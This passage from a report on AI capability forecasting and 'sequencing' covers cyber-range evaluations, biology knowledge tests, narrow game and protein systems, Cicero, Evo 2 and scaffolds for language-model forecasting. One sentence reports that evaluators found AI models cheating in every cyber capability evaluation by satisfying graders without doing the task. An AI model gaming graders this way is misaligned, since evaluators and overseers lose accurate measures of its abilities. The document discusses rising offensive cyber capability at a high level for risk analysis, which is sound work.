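More recent evidence comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must attack in many steps. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), both models solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI describes this as a rapid advance since April.

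Such a jump could happen without cyber skill improving faster than general capability. The best version of GPT-5.6 had an ECI score of 161, and GPT-6 Astra had 169. If success on the range follows a steep S-shaped curve, 8 points of general progress could take a model from almost certain failure to almost certain success. Epoch AI's cyber index also can't show whether cyber skill improved faster, because it is scaled to the pace of the general index.

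A model's level of cyber skill sometimes differs from its general level. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures the two on separate scales. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese open-weight model was similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but similar on cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That put it about two months further along in cyber than in general capability. The difference is small, and the two reference models come from companies with different strengths.

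Open-weight models as a group have also caught up faster in cyber. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, they were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months behind by mid-2026. The trends report put their general lag at 4 to 8 months in late 2025.

### Why cyber may pull ahead

A computer can easily check whether a cyberattack on a test system has worked, so cyber skills are well suited to reinforcement learning. A model can also test its own work during a task, find out what failed and try again.

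AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, measured this second advantage. Extra computation during a task helped most in programming, cyber and mathematics, where models can check their work. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual compute budget.

When AISI raised the budget for cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), the length of tasks that leading models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 to 14 hours. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, that sevenfold increase equals about 13 months of progress.

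Among models released over the previous year, newer ones gained more from the larger budget, so the cyber trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The 4.7-month estimate used the smaller budget, so it probably understates how fast cyber skill was growing. Software scores also rise with larger budgets, so this doesn't show that cyber skill is growing faster than software skill. It suggests that both will improve faster than skills with slow or unclear feedback. A model can't test whether a treaty it drafts will hold, so cheaper computation may speed up progress in cyberattack more than in treaty advice.

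Cyber skill also overlaps with programming, which developers work harder to improve than almost any other skill. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that further gains could follow quickly if offensive cyber skill is a by-product of better autonomy, reasoning and coding. In that case, cyber skill would keep improving even if no company trained for it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

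However, the by-product explanation is incomplete, because cyber skill doesn't always track software-engineering skill. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks but significantly weaker on a private software-engineering test. Model rankings also differ between cyber tests. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of a set of security puzzles and Mythos Preview 65.6%, but Mythos Preview led by 57.2% to 40.7% on a test of building working exploits.

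A model can sometimes satisfy an automatic grader without doing the task as intended. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cyber scores may therefore be too high when evaluators miss the cheating. They may also be too low when evaluators set a small budget.

### What a knowledge test leaves out

Cyber tests require a model to carry out an attack, at least in simulation, while most of the biology results come from written answers. WMDP deliberately leaves out the most sensitive information, and *The LLM Mirage* (2026) objects that the benchmark mainly measures knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a procedure. The *Beam Model Technical Report* likewise warns that a higher chemistry score does not by itself show an ability to make weapons.

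*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) compared two Amazon models on the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP and on two written tests of finding errors in laboratory protocols. Nova Premier beat the smaller Nova Pro on all four, but its lead was larger on the protocol tests. Procedural skill may therefore rise faster with general capability than WMDP scores do, although a comparison of two models can't establish that.

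Written protocols still leave out the physical work. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has so far helped mainly with computer-based tasks and that hands-on skill remains a substantial barrier, which trials with novices in real laboratories have also found. Cyberattacks have no comparable physical step, so a high cyber score is more worrying than an equally high biology score.

The 0.88 correlation between hazardous biology knowledge and general capability does little to help predict when weapons-relevant biology will become dangerous. That depends on the hardest part of the job, which for a novice is probably the laboratory work. Models could reach the ceiling on WMDP years before they can help a novice through that work, or they could soon guide people step by step well enough that hands-on skill matters less, and their WMDP scores would look the same either way.

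## Narrow systems that advance on their own schedule

General-purpose models tend to improve at many skills together, but a system that does only one thing doesn't have to follow that trend. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. In late 2025, 28 years later, the best general-purpose language models still did poorly against chess engines. That lead is far longer than any that a targeted boost to a general model has produced. A 10-point boost equals less than nine months of progress at the current pace.

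Chess therefore refutes the strong claim that nobody can raise one skill without raising the others, at least if the claim covers every kind of AI. Critics of sequencing can reply that nobody knows how to build a narrow system for the skills that matter, such as negotiating a treaty. Successful narrow systems have usually had four advantages:

- A fixed objective. Checkmate ends every chess game, whoever is playing.
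- Plentiful data, or a way to generate it. A program can play millions of games against itself.
- Cheap checking. The rules determine who won, so training needs no human judge.
- An architecture that fits the problem, such as a search through possible moves.

### AlphaZero: data from self-play

DeepMind's AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a board position and gives a probability for each move, p, and a value, v, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the training loop:

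1. Start with random weights, so that the program knows only the rules.
2. In each position, explore many possible continuations. The search favours moves that it has rarely tried, that the network considers likely, or that have led to good positions so far.
3. Turn the number of visits to each move into a new set of probabilities, π, and choose a move from it. Both sides play this way until the game ends.
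4. Score the result, z, as −1, 0 or 1.
5. Adjust the weights so that v moves closer to z and p moves closer to π, then play more games with the updated network.

Step 5 minimises the loss

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²,

where the last term keeps the weights θ small. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, but the search spends 25%, 70% and 5% of its visits on them. The middle term is then 1.10, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.75 if the network matched the search exactly. If the network valued the position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term adds 0.8² = 0.64.

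The loop works because searching ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. The network learns to predict what the search would find, so the next search starts from better guesses.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training in which 5,000 specialised chips generated games. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew 72. It examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, because its neural network directed the search to the most promising moves.

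Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm and almost the same settings for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but trained a separate network for each game. The method was therefore general, even though each trained system was narrow. Publishing such a method helps anyone whose problem has the same advantages, whether the problem is harmless or not.

### AlphaFold: data from evolution and laboratories

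AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It relies on data from evolution because it can't generate its own by playing a game. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only alongside a compensating mutation in the other. Positions that change together across related proteins are therefore probably close together in space.

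Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, explain how the system uses this information:

1. Search databases for related sequences and line them up in a table, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position. If similar proteins have known structures, retrieve a few of those as well.
2. Pass the table through 48 network blocks, together with a second table that has an entry for every pair of positions. Each table updates the other. The network compares pairs in groups of three, because distances in space must be consistent. If A is 5 units from B and B is 5 units from C, then A can't be more than 10 units from C.
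3. Place all the amino acids at a single point, then move and rotate them until they form a structure.
4. Feed the result back through the network several times, and estimate how reliable each part is.

AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures that scientists had measured over decades. The archive covered about 100,000 different proteins, and measuring a single structure could take months or years. To get more examples, Jumper and colleagues had a trained network predict about 350,000 further structures. They kept the confident predictions and trained a new network on both these and the measured structures.

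In 2020 AlphaFold entered CASP14, a blind test on unpublished protein structures. Its median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. But its accuracy fell sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences, so even within its own field its performance depended on the available data.

### Poker and Stratego

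Negotiators hide information from each other, such as the worst deal they would accept. Players also hide information in poker and the board game Stratego, so these games are closer to bargaining than chess and Go, which have no hidden information.

Libratus plays two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes its three modules. Before the match, the first simplified the game, for instance by treating a $101 bet like a $100 bet, and worked out a strategy for the simpler version. During play, the second calculated a more detailed strategy for the current situation. Overnight, the third worked out replies to the bet sizes that opponents had used most.

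The program developed its advance strategy by playing against itself and tracking regret, which is how much more each action would have earned than the program's average. Suppose folding would have earned 0 chips, calling 2 and raising 5, and the program chose among them with equal probability. Its average is 2.33, so its regret is −2.33 for folding, −0.33 for calling and +2.67 for raising, and it raises more often next time. Over many simulated games, the average regret approaches zero and the strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

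In January 2017 Libratus beat four professional poker players over 120,000 hands, by an average of 0.147 big blinds (a compulsory bet) per hand. Its detailed calculation during play was essential. Using only the strategy it had prepared in advance, Libratus roughly tied with the previous best poker program, which the full system clearly beat.

Stratego is too large for this approach. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, which allows about 10⁶⁶ starting positions, compared with about 1,000 pairs of cards in poker. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues therefore built DeepNash, which plays without any search (*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

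Ordinary self-play can cycle in such games, as each new strategy beats the last and then loses to the next. DeepNash penalises departures from a reference strategy, so learning settles at a stable point. That point becomes the new reference, and the process repeats until the strategy is close to an equilibrium. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players and reached third place on Gravon, the largest online Stratego site.

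Libratus and DeepNash show that narrow systems can handle bluffing and hidden information, but both benefit from a property of two-player zero-sum games. An equilibrium strategy in a balanced game of this kind can't lose on average, whoever the opponent is. Neither system had to learn what its opponents wanted or how to gain their trust. Brown and Sandholm list negotiation, cybersecurity and military applications among the possible uses of such methods, so progress on these methods does not clearly favour coordination.

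### Cicero: negotiation inside a game

Meta's Cicero, which plays Diplomacy, is the narrow system closest to a coordination skill. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Each turn, they negotiate in private and then move at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises.

Self-play is much less useful in multiplayer Diplomacy. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that an earlier program was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did badly in games with several people, because it had learned conventions that its human allies did not share. Their program Cicero therefore also learned from 125,261 online games between people, about 40,000 of which included conversations.

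Cicero has a dialogue model, which writes messages, and a planning module, which chooses moves. They communicate through "intents", which are lists of the moves that Cicero and the other player are expected to make. A turn works like this:

1. A model trained on human games predicts each player's moves from the board and the conversation.
2. The planner adjusts the predictions to account for what each player stands to gain.
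3. It chooses Cicero's best move, along with a move by the other player that would help Cicero and that the player might plausibly make. These form the intent.
4. The dialogue model writes a message that fits the intent, such as a request for support in attacking Bulgaria.
5. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or give away too much.
6. Whenever Cicero sends or receives a message, the planner starts again.

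In step 2, the predicted probability of a move is proportional to

(probability from human games) × exp(value of the move / λ),

where λ determines how closely the prediction stays to typical human behaviour. Suppose an ally has promised to withdraw, and the human data suggest a 90% chance that the promise is sincere. If attacking would be worth 0.1 more to the ally, the predicted chance of an attack rises from 10% to 12% when λ is 0.5, and to 45% when λ is 0.05. Cicero can thus distrust a promise without a separate lie detector.

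Linking the modules made the messages more consistent with Cicero's plan. Experts judged 93% of them consistent, compared with 83% when the dialogue model received the board state but not the intent.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league without the other players knowing that it was an AI. It scored 25.8% on average, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. The scores appear to add up to 100% per game, which would make an equal share 14.3% and Cicero's average about 1.8 times that. The scores measure only how much Cicero won for itself, so they don't show whether its agreements were good for everyone. The league allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, which may have hidden some of Cicero's mistakes.

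Cicero's planner wouldn't work outside Diplomacy, because an intent can contain only moves on the game's map and can't represent a tariff or an inspection clause. Even within the game, Cicero planned its messages only around the current turn's moves and ignored how those messages would affect longer-term relationships. The planner also couldn't decide, as diplomats do, to ask a question, explain a move or reveal a secret at the right moment.

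### Biological design models

Specialisation can also make dangerous skills arrive sooner. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute and its partners, works with DNA instead of human language. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), it learned to predict the next letter of DNA from about 9 trillion letters and can process a million at a time. Its objective is fixed, its data are a product of evolution, and its architecture suits very long sequences.

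Most of the intended uses are beneficial. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) reports that in tests on BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, Evo 2 was over 90% accurate at telling harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones. The developers hope others will build more specialised models on it. They kept some pathogens out of its training data.

Evo 2 can write DNA as well as analyse it, but nobody can tell from a computer alone whether a new genome works. In 2025, *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* pointed out that no laboratory had made and tested a genome designed by Evo 2. Researchers have since used Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Chan and colleagues report that 16 of the designs produced viable viruses and differed substantially from known sequences.

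The result shows that a system with no general reasoning ability can produce working phage genomes. It is far from showing that a model can design a human pathogen, because phages don't infect people and these designs started from a small, well-studied one. Checking designs is also becoming cheaper. Chan and colleagues describe protein-engineering systems that combine AI design with automated construction and testing, then use the results to update the model. If that approach spreads to other kinds of design, it will remove one of the main obstacles that have slowed narrow systems in biology.

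A dangerous skill can therefore arrive through either a general model or a specialised one, but the lead-time formula covers only general models. A specialised model could cross a dangerous threshold without any change in the Epoch Capabilities Index. A coordination skill that arrives before general models become dangerous might still arrive after a specialised model does.

### Whether narrow systems stay ahead

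Language models overtook many specialised language programs, so general models might eventually overtake other narrow systems too. In chess, they have long remained behind specialised programs. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), a test of more than 50 models, only the strongest reasoning models consistently beat an opponent that moved at random. OpenAI's o3, at its low reasoning setting, reached a rating of 758, while the best human players are rated above 2,800.

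General models seem to depend on having seen similar positions. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that their skill was concentrated in positions their training data probably covered well. *Game Arena* (2026), which tested ten leading models from February 2026, reports a similar pattern. Games were roughly even in the opening, where models can rely on memorised moves, and differences between models appeared in the middle of the game.

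Some of this weakness comes from a lack of training. In *ChessArena* (2025), a small language model improved markedly after training on chess. Another chess-trained model chose a legal move 99.5% of the time when given a list of legal moves, but only 85.1% of the time without one. Companies have little reason to fix this, since chess engines are free. These tests also predate the strongest current models. Shadarevian and colleagues found that the leading general models already play almost perfectly on small card games with a known solution.

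Specialised systems have less of an advantage in other fields. The best forecasting bots, for example, are built around general models, and no separate forecasting engine has stayed ahead of them. In protein design, by contrast, many general models can't reliably produce a usable sequence.

A general model can also build a specialised system instead of competing with one. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash write and revise game-playing programs. Each program combined a search method that worked for every game with advice about a particular game, such as which moves look promising and who is ahead. An automatic system ran the programs against opponents, kept the successful ones and prompted the model for further changes.

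Li and colleagues compared the resulting search methods with 15 established ones, including the search rule that AlphaZero uses.

| Test games | Number | Share of games in which the new method ranked above AlphaZero's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Games used in development | 50 | 65% |
| Existing games not used in development | 19 | 62% |
| Newly generated games | 360 | 70% |
| Games with trained neural networks | 17 | 53% |

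The improvement carried over to unfamiliar games, so the model had found more than tricks for the 50 games it practised on. The improvement disappeared when the programs used trained neural networks, where the result of 53% was statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

Across ten classic games, dedicated engines at medium and high difficulty still beat the new programs nearly every time. Even against engines on the easiest settings, the programs scored at most 7% in chess and 10% in Go on a small board, but 32% to 41% in Othello. Li and colleagues conclude that better search can't make up for missing knowledge about who is winning.

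In two simple games, Leduc poker and liar's dice, the model also wrote code that guessed an opponent's hidden cards or dice from the opponent's earlier moves. This made the programs easier for a perfect opponent to exploit, because such an opponent can mislead them. A negotiation tool that infers the other side's priorities from their offers could have the same weakness.

If general models get better at this kind of programming, narrow systems will no longer advance on a separate schedule, because their arrival will depend on how well general models can program. The same ability could produce a treaty-checking tool or a cyberattack tool. People would still choose which tools to build first, but the choice would matter most in fields where a computer can check the results, since Li and colleagues' system used such checks to select which programs to keep.

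### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a future built from specialised systems. He argued that AI grows out of research and development, in which people build systems for particular tasks. Automating that work would produce more such systems, faster. Together, they could eventually do everything people expect of a general superintelligence, including developing new services, without any single agent that pursues broad goals of its own. Each service would have a limited task, budget and time to finish.

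If Drexler is right, sequencing becomes much easier, because a society that gets its AI as separate services can fund the ones that help with coordination and hold back the dangerous ones. The experiment by Li and colleagues resembles a small version of his idea, because a general model acts as a service that produces other services. But Drexler wrote before general-purpose language models became the industry's main product. Companies now usually train one broad model and adapt it to many tasks instead of assembling many narrow ones.

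A more basic objection is that open-ended bargaining and policy work have few of the advantages that made AlphaZero and AlphaFold possible. Governments disagree about what a good treaty is, so there is no fixed objective. There are few comparable treaties to learn from, and self-play can teach a system conventions that people don't share, as it did in Diplomacy. Nobody can check quickly whether an agreement will hold for twenty years. Negotiators can also introduce new issues at any time, so there is no fixed set of moves to search.

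This objection applies to the whole job more than to its parts. Once each party to a negotiation has stated how much it values every option, finding a deal they all accept is a well-defined search problem. In the six-party negotiation, a simple program found such deals more often than most of the language models did. Other parts of the work, such as spotting undeclared facilities in satellite images, also have clear answers to train on.

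It is harder to get the parties to say honestly what they value and to notice when the list of issues leaves something out. Cicero was built from specialised modules, and it worked because all the information they needed to exchange could be expressed as a list of moves. Policy work has no such common format. A general model could translate between people and specialised tools, but it would need to understand the negotiation well enough to choose the right questions for each tool, which requires some of the general ability that Drexler's approach was meant to avoid.

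## Scaffolds, retrieval and pooled answers

AlphaZero and Cicero each needed their own training. A cheaper way to build a specialised system is to write a scaffold around a general model without changing its weights. The scaffold controls what the model reads, which tools it can use, how many times it answers and how its answers are combined. Because the weights stay the same, a forecasting scaffold does not make the model itself any better at biology or cyberattack.

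### A forecasting pipeline

Forecasting systems are a well-documented example. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built an early one around GPT-4. It works in six steps:

1. Write search queries. The model writes some from the question itself and others from sub-questions. For an election, it might look for campaign finances and economic figures as well as polls.
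2. Retrieve news articles published before the date of the forecast.
3. Rank the articles. A cheaper model rates each one's relevance from its title and first 250 words, then summarises the best. The forecasting model reads the top 15 summaries.
4. Reason. The prompt tells the model to restate the question, argue for both outcomes, weigh the arguments, and check its estimate against how often similar events have happened.
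5. Sample six forecasts, three from GPT-4 and three from a version fine-tuned on forecasts that had beaten the human crowd.
6. Combine them with a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out the most extreme values.

The best of 14 models without this pipeline had a Brier score of 0.208 (lower is better), and the human crowd scored 0.149. The full system scored 0.179, about halfway between the two.

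Part of that gain came from fine-tuning. With unmodified GPT-4 alone, the pipeline scored 0.186 with news articles and 0.206 without them, so nearly all of the scaffold's benefit came from retrieval and very little from the carefully chosen prompts.

Some later systems correct for over- or under-confidence. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found that language models hedge, for instance by forecasting 60% when they should forecast 85%. Their system multiplies the logarithm of the odds by √3, which turns a forecast of 70% into 81%. This change lowers the expected Brier score only if events forecast at 70% happen more than about 76% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts. Halawi and colleagues gained nothing from such corrections, because their system was already well calibrated.

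Alur and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater also let the model choose each search after reading the results of the last one. They compared several versions of their system on ForecastBench.

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Searches planned in advance | 0.1174 |
| Searches chosen along the way | 0.1140 |
| With a supervisor model that checks disagreements | 0.1125 |
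| Full system, with the correction for hedging | 0.1076 |

The correction takes one line of arithmetic and helped more than the supervisor did. Supervisors that only read the ten forecasts and picked or wrote a final answer did worse than a simple average. The supervisor helped when it could run new searches to settle disagreements. But Murphy (2026) tried a similar supervisor in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* and found that it did worse than averaging.

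Search helped far more on 64 live prediction-market questions, where it improved the score from 0.361 to 0.100. The live test withheld market prices, which summarise much of the same news. Without search, the system did worse than always answering 50%. Live questions also avoid a problem with old ones, where a search may turn up the answer. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results revealed later information, too few to change their scores much.

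### The arithmetic of pooling

Averaging several forecasts helps because some of their errors cancel. Suppose that n forecasts each have an error variance of V and that every pair of errors correlates at c. The sum of the errors has a variance of nV + n(n−1)cV. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, which as a share of V is

(1 − c)/n + c.

Averaging ten forecasts with a pairwise correlation of 0.6 leaves 0.04 + 0.6 = 64% of a single forecast's variance. Adding more forecasts shrinks only the first term, so the share never falls below 60%.

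| Correlation between errors | 3 forecasts | 10 forecasts | Unlimited forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 47% | 28% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 73% | 64% | 60% |
| 0.77 | 85% | 79% | 77% |

Repeated runs of one system share most of their errors. A single run of the system that Alur and colleagues built scored 0.1182, and the average of ten runs scored 0.1140. The formula also works for mean squared error, and these two scores imply a correlation of 0.96 between the runs' errors. The average of unlimited runs would score about 0.1135, so ten runs provide nine tenths of the possible gain.

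Mixing different models can do better. If a pooled forecast is the average of any set of forecasts, its squared error equals their mean squared error minus their mean squared distance from the pooled forecast. Suppose two models forecast 60% and 80% and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The pooled forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09, and the difference of 0.01 is each forecast's squared distance from 70%.

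Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, used this idea to choose the best combination of five forecasts from a pool of five models. They tried all 101 combinations with at most three forecasts per model. The best had two forecasts from a fine-tuned open-weight model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked only third by itself, but excluding it lowered the score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where a perfect forecaster gets 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because another model could easily take its place. The researchers chose and scored the combinations on the same 113 questions, so the best one's score may be partly due to chance.

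In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) instead used 160 older questions to learn how much weight to give each of 15 models. On 94 newer questions, the weighted combinations beat every individual model and every simple average. The study also shows that old questions can mislead, since the apparent lead of large commercial models over small ones shrank from 35.8% to 8.9% on questions whose answers no model could have seen in training.

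### Why models make similar errors

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus questions. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the pooling formula, averaging three such models helps only as much as averaging 1.18 independent ones.

Spiro suggests three causes but does not test them. The companies train on much of the same internet text, so their models absorb the same stories and assumptions about what usually happens. Post-training on human feedback may teach them similar habits, and all three models are transformers. The models also all overestimated the chance of a "yes" outcome, by 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging their forecasts can't remove a bias they share.

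The 0.77 correlation overstates how many mistakes the models share. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always gave the correct probability would have identical errors, so their errors would correlate at 1 even though neither had made a mistake.

### The same model with different scaffolds

In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) ran three models with two scaffolds. In the default scaffold, the model searches the web, discusses the evidence and states a probability. In the structured one, AuditForecast, the model first chooses a quantitative method, such as a formula for how far a share price tends to move, and looks up the numbers needed to calculate a base probability. It then lists relevant facts that the method leaves out, merges any that overlap, and assigns each a multiplier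 for the odds.

For example, a base probability of 40% means odds of 0.67. If a ceasefire multiplies the odds by 1.5 and weak earnings multiply them by 0.8, the final odds are 0.8, or a probability of 44%.

The team tested both scaffolds on questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi in April and May 2026, before anyone knew the answers.

| Model | Polymarket, default | Polymarket, structured | Kalshi, default | Kalshi, structured |
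|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1342 | 0.1225 | 0.1028 | 0.0870 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.1387 | 0.1270 | 0.1280 | 0.1074 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.1603 | 0.1420 | 0.1699 | 0.1284 |

On Polymarket, GPT-5.4-mini with the structured scaffold forecast better than the full GPT-5.4 with the default scaffold. But many of the questions asked whether a share or cryptocurrency would pass a certain price, which suits a formula. Sports questions have no standard formula, and GPT-5.4 barely improved on Polymarket's (0.2538 to 0.2517). There is also no standard formula for predicting whether two governments will sign a treaty. However, forecasts on Kalshi's entertainment questions did improve.

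Murphy tested a single component, a running summary of the evidence with a probability that the model updates after each search. This component raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 3.0 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 100, but did not clearly change GPT-5.4's. Multiplying the odds by a number for each search result worked worse than letting the model state a new probability. Cao and colleagues found the opposite in a test on 37 questions. Their scaffold merges overlapping evidence first, which may explain the difference, since multiplying once for each of two reports of the same event counts that event twice.

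A good score doesn't always mean that the language model contributed much. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that the gain may come from retrieval, averaging or ordinary statistics. In Murphy's tests, the full system scored 73.3. A program with no language model scored 69.9 by repeating the market price or the historical base rate.

The evidence on negotiation is less encouraging, and it mostly concerns instructions rather than added search or tools. When models had to state their terms before each offer, more car sales failed. In the six-party negotiation, GPT-4o mini's success depended heavily on the reasoning steps in its prompt. These results show that structure can matter, but not which structure makes a good mediator.

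Scaffolds can help more with tasks that a computer can check. In tests by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with a simple scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real software. The same model reached 62% with the best public scaffold, which used methods tailored to the test. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores of 55% with a simple scaffold and 66% with better ones by January 2026. They thought the predicted gap was smaller because fewer people had tried to improve scaffolds for Cybench. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, a larger computing budget per task had a greater effect on cyber skill.

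### Gains as training compute and as months

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such gains, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a scaffold raises the score of a model trained with compute C from 60% to 70%. If a model without the scaffold would need training compute C′ to reach 70%, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. They estimated it from published results.

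| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost per use, relative to the plain model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 | 10 times |
| Agent that plans and learns from mistakes, on a programming test | More than 10 | About 80 times |
| Second model that picks the best of 100 answers, on a mathematics test | More than 26 | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 | The same |

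These figures apply only to the tests used. More training compute improves a model at nearly everything, whereas a calculator helps mainly with arithmetic. Newer evidence is limited. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, a follow-up, identifies problems with the unit and calls for experiments on how well techniques combine. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* measures compute-equivalent gains experimentally, but for training algorithms rather than scaffolds.

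Months of progress are a more useful measure for sequencing. Lu gave models of different ages the same questions and news articles, so we can estimate how fast the models themselves improved. The Brier score fell by about 4% a month, from 0.188 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 0.135 for o3, released in April 2025.

The structured scaffold lowered GPT-5.4's score by 9% on Polymarket and 15% on Kalshi. At an improvement rate of 4% a month, compounded, these reductions equal 2.3 and 4.2 months of progress, or about 3 and 5 ECI points at 14 points a year. The largest reduction on either market was Gemini 3 Flash's 24% on Kalshi, which equals about seven months of progress, or 8 points.

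The conversion depends on several assumptions:

- Scores fall by the same percentage on different sets of questions. In fact, part of every Brier score comes from chance, and that part varies with the questions.
- Models still improve at the pace of 2024 and 2025.
- GPT-4o and o3 represent general progress. But o3 forecast unusually well for its ECI, so the true pace was probably slower and the scaffold's gain worth more months.
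- The default scaffold is the right starting point. It already includes web search, so the gain over a model with no scaffold would be larger.

### Whether weak or strong models gain more

The evidence is mixed. Davidson and colleagues reported that step-by-step prompting typically helps larger models more, and that some techniques work only in large enough models. The AI Security Institute likewise found that newer models gained more from a larger budget on cyber tasks.

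Cao and colleagues tested three models on forecasting. Gemini 3 Flash had the worst scores and gained the most, but it answered a different set of questions from the other two. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini shared a set of questions and gained about equally on both markets. In Murphy's test, the larger Gemini model gained more than the smaller one, but GPT-5.4, which started highest, gained nothing.

Weak models benefit most when a scaffold prevents a basic failure. The open-weight model Kimi K2.5 submitted answers to only 6% of market questions without the running summary, but 82% with it. Murphy left this model out of the main results because its improved score mostly reflected fewer missing answers. A user would still care about that improvement, since a forecaster that rarely answers is of little use.

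Gains for weaker models are especially useful for sequencing because they make a coordination skill available at a lower level of general capability. In the 2024 pipeline, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scored 0.183 and fine-tuned GPT-4 scored 0.182, so a much weaker model could do the task almost as well.

### Scaffolds as a tool for sequencing

Scaffolds are cheap enough for outsiders to build. Davidson and colleagues found that when a scaffold required fine-tuning, it typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Prompting requires no fine-tuning. A university team built AuditForecast, which beat three "deep research" agents on Polymarket questions at a lower cost per question. A foreign ministry could likewise build a forecaster on a commercial model without needing the model's developer to change anything.

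Attackers have the same freedom. Some components, such as a rule that turns a 70% forecast into 81%, help with forecasting but not with breaking into a network. Search, tools and repeated attempts help with both. Repeated attempts help more when a computer can check whether one succeeded. If each attempt at a task succeeds 10% of the time, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. Averaging ten forecasts, by contrast, can't remove the errors they share.

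Lead time depends on the difference between the boosts to the two skills, and in current figures the dangerous skill gets the larger boost. The AI Security Institute's larger computing budget produced a gain equal to about 13 months of cyber progress, or 15 ECI points at the current general pace, against 3 to 8 points for the structured forecasting scaffold. The comparison is rough, because one experiment added computing power and the other reorganised the work, but it suggests that general advances in scaffolds may bring cyberattack forward more than forecasting. Funders who want the opposite effect would have to pay for components that only forecasters need. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers leave a safety buffer by applying protections before a model reaches a dangerous level, to allow for improvements that others add later.

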